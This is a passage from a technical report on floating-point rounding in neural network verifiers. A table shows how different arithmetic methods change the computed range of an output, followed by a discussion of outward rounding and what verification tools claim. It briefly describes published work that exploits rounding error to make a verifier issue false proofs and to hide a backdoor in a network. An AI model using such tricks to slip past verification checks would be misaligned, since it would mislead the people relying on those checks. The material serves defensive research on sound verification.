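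| Method | Range of q | Is q below 0.5? | Is q above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 0.9 to 1 | no | yes |
| Ordinary 64-bit intervals | 0 to 0 | yes | no |
| 64-bit intervals, rounded outward | 0 to 2 | undecided | undecided |
| Cancelling 2⁵³ before computing | 0.9 to 1 | no | yes |

The ordinary intervals give a false proof of the first property for the exact network. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) used rounding errors to build networks whose real robustness was very different from what a complete verifier computed, and to hide a backdoor. The simplest version has unusual weights that make it easy to spot, but they showed how to disguise it. Slightly perturbing the weights defeats this particular attack.

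Verifiers can also produce false proofs for ordinary trained networks. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs on which a complete verifier's robustness claim was wrong. Such errors are easiest to exploit where the margin is barely positive, because a small rounding error can then reverse the prediction. The false proofs that Zhao and colleagues encountered while building CLEVEREST came from a similar weakness in abstract networks that mixed very large and very small weights.

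The second property, that q stays above 0.5, shows a different problem. If a verifier cancels 2⁵³ first, it proves the property, and the proof is correct in exact arithmetic. But a deployed network that performs the operations in the written order outputs zero and violates the property. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szasz and colleagues (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs. They built networks that behave differently depending on the order or precision of the operations, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

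### Sound rounding and its cost

The standard defence is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the table, this widens the range of q to [0, 2], which contains both the exact values and the computed zero. The verifier can no longer prove either property, but it doesn't return a false result.

The wider bounds can also make the verifier miss valid proofs. Suppose a neuron adds 1,000 values of about 1. If every addition rounds outward, the final bound can move by up to about 0.04 in 32-bit arithmetic, so a proof with a margin of 0.03 could fail. In 64-bit arithmetic, the bound moves by less than one ten-billionth, but the calculations take more memory and are much slower on many graphics processors. Standard matrix routines on these processors also round to the nearest representable number, so a verifier must use special operations or allow for the error.

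Outward rounding alone doesn't guarantee practical soundness. If the verifier cancels 2⁵³ before it computes the bounds, rounding outward barely changes the range of 0.9 to 1, and the deployed network can still output zero. The bounds must also account for the order and precision of the operations in the software that runs the network. If the order can vary between runs, they must cover every possible order.

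Among the thirteen tool descriptions from 2026, only PyRAT's claims floating-point soundness, and only for computations on a CPU. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists PyRAT on a machine without a GPU. In 2026 it ran on a machine with one, so the claim doesn't cover any bounds it computed on the GPU. According to its description, α,β-CROWN can use either 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. Using 64 bits makes rounding errors much smaller, but without outward rounding it doesn't rule out a false proof.
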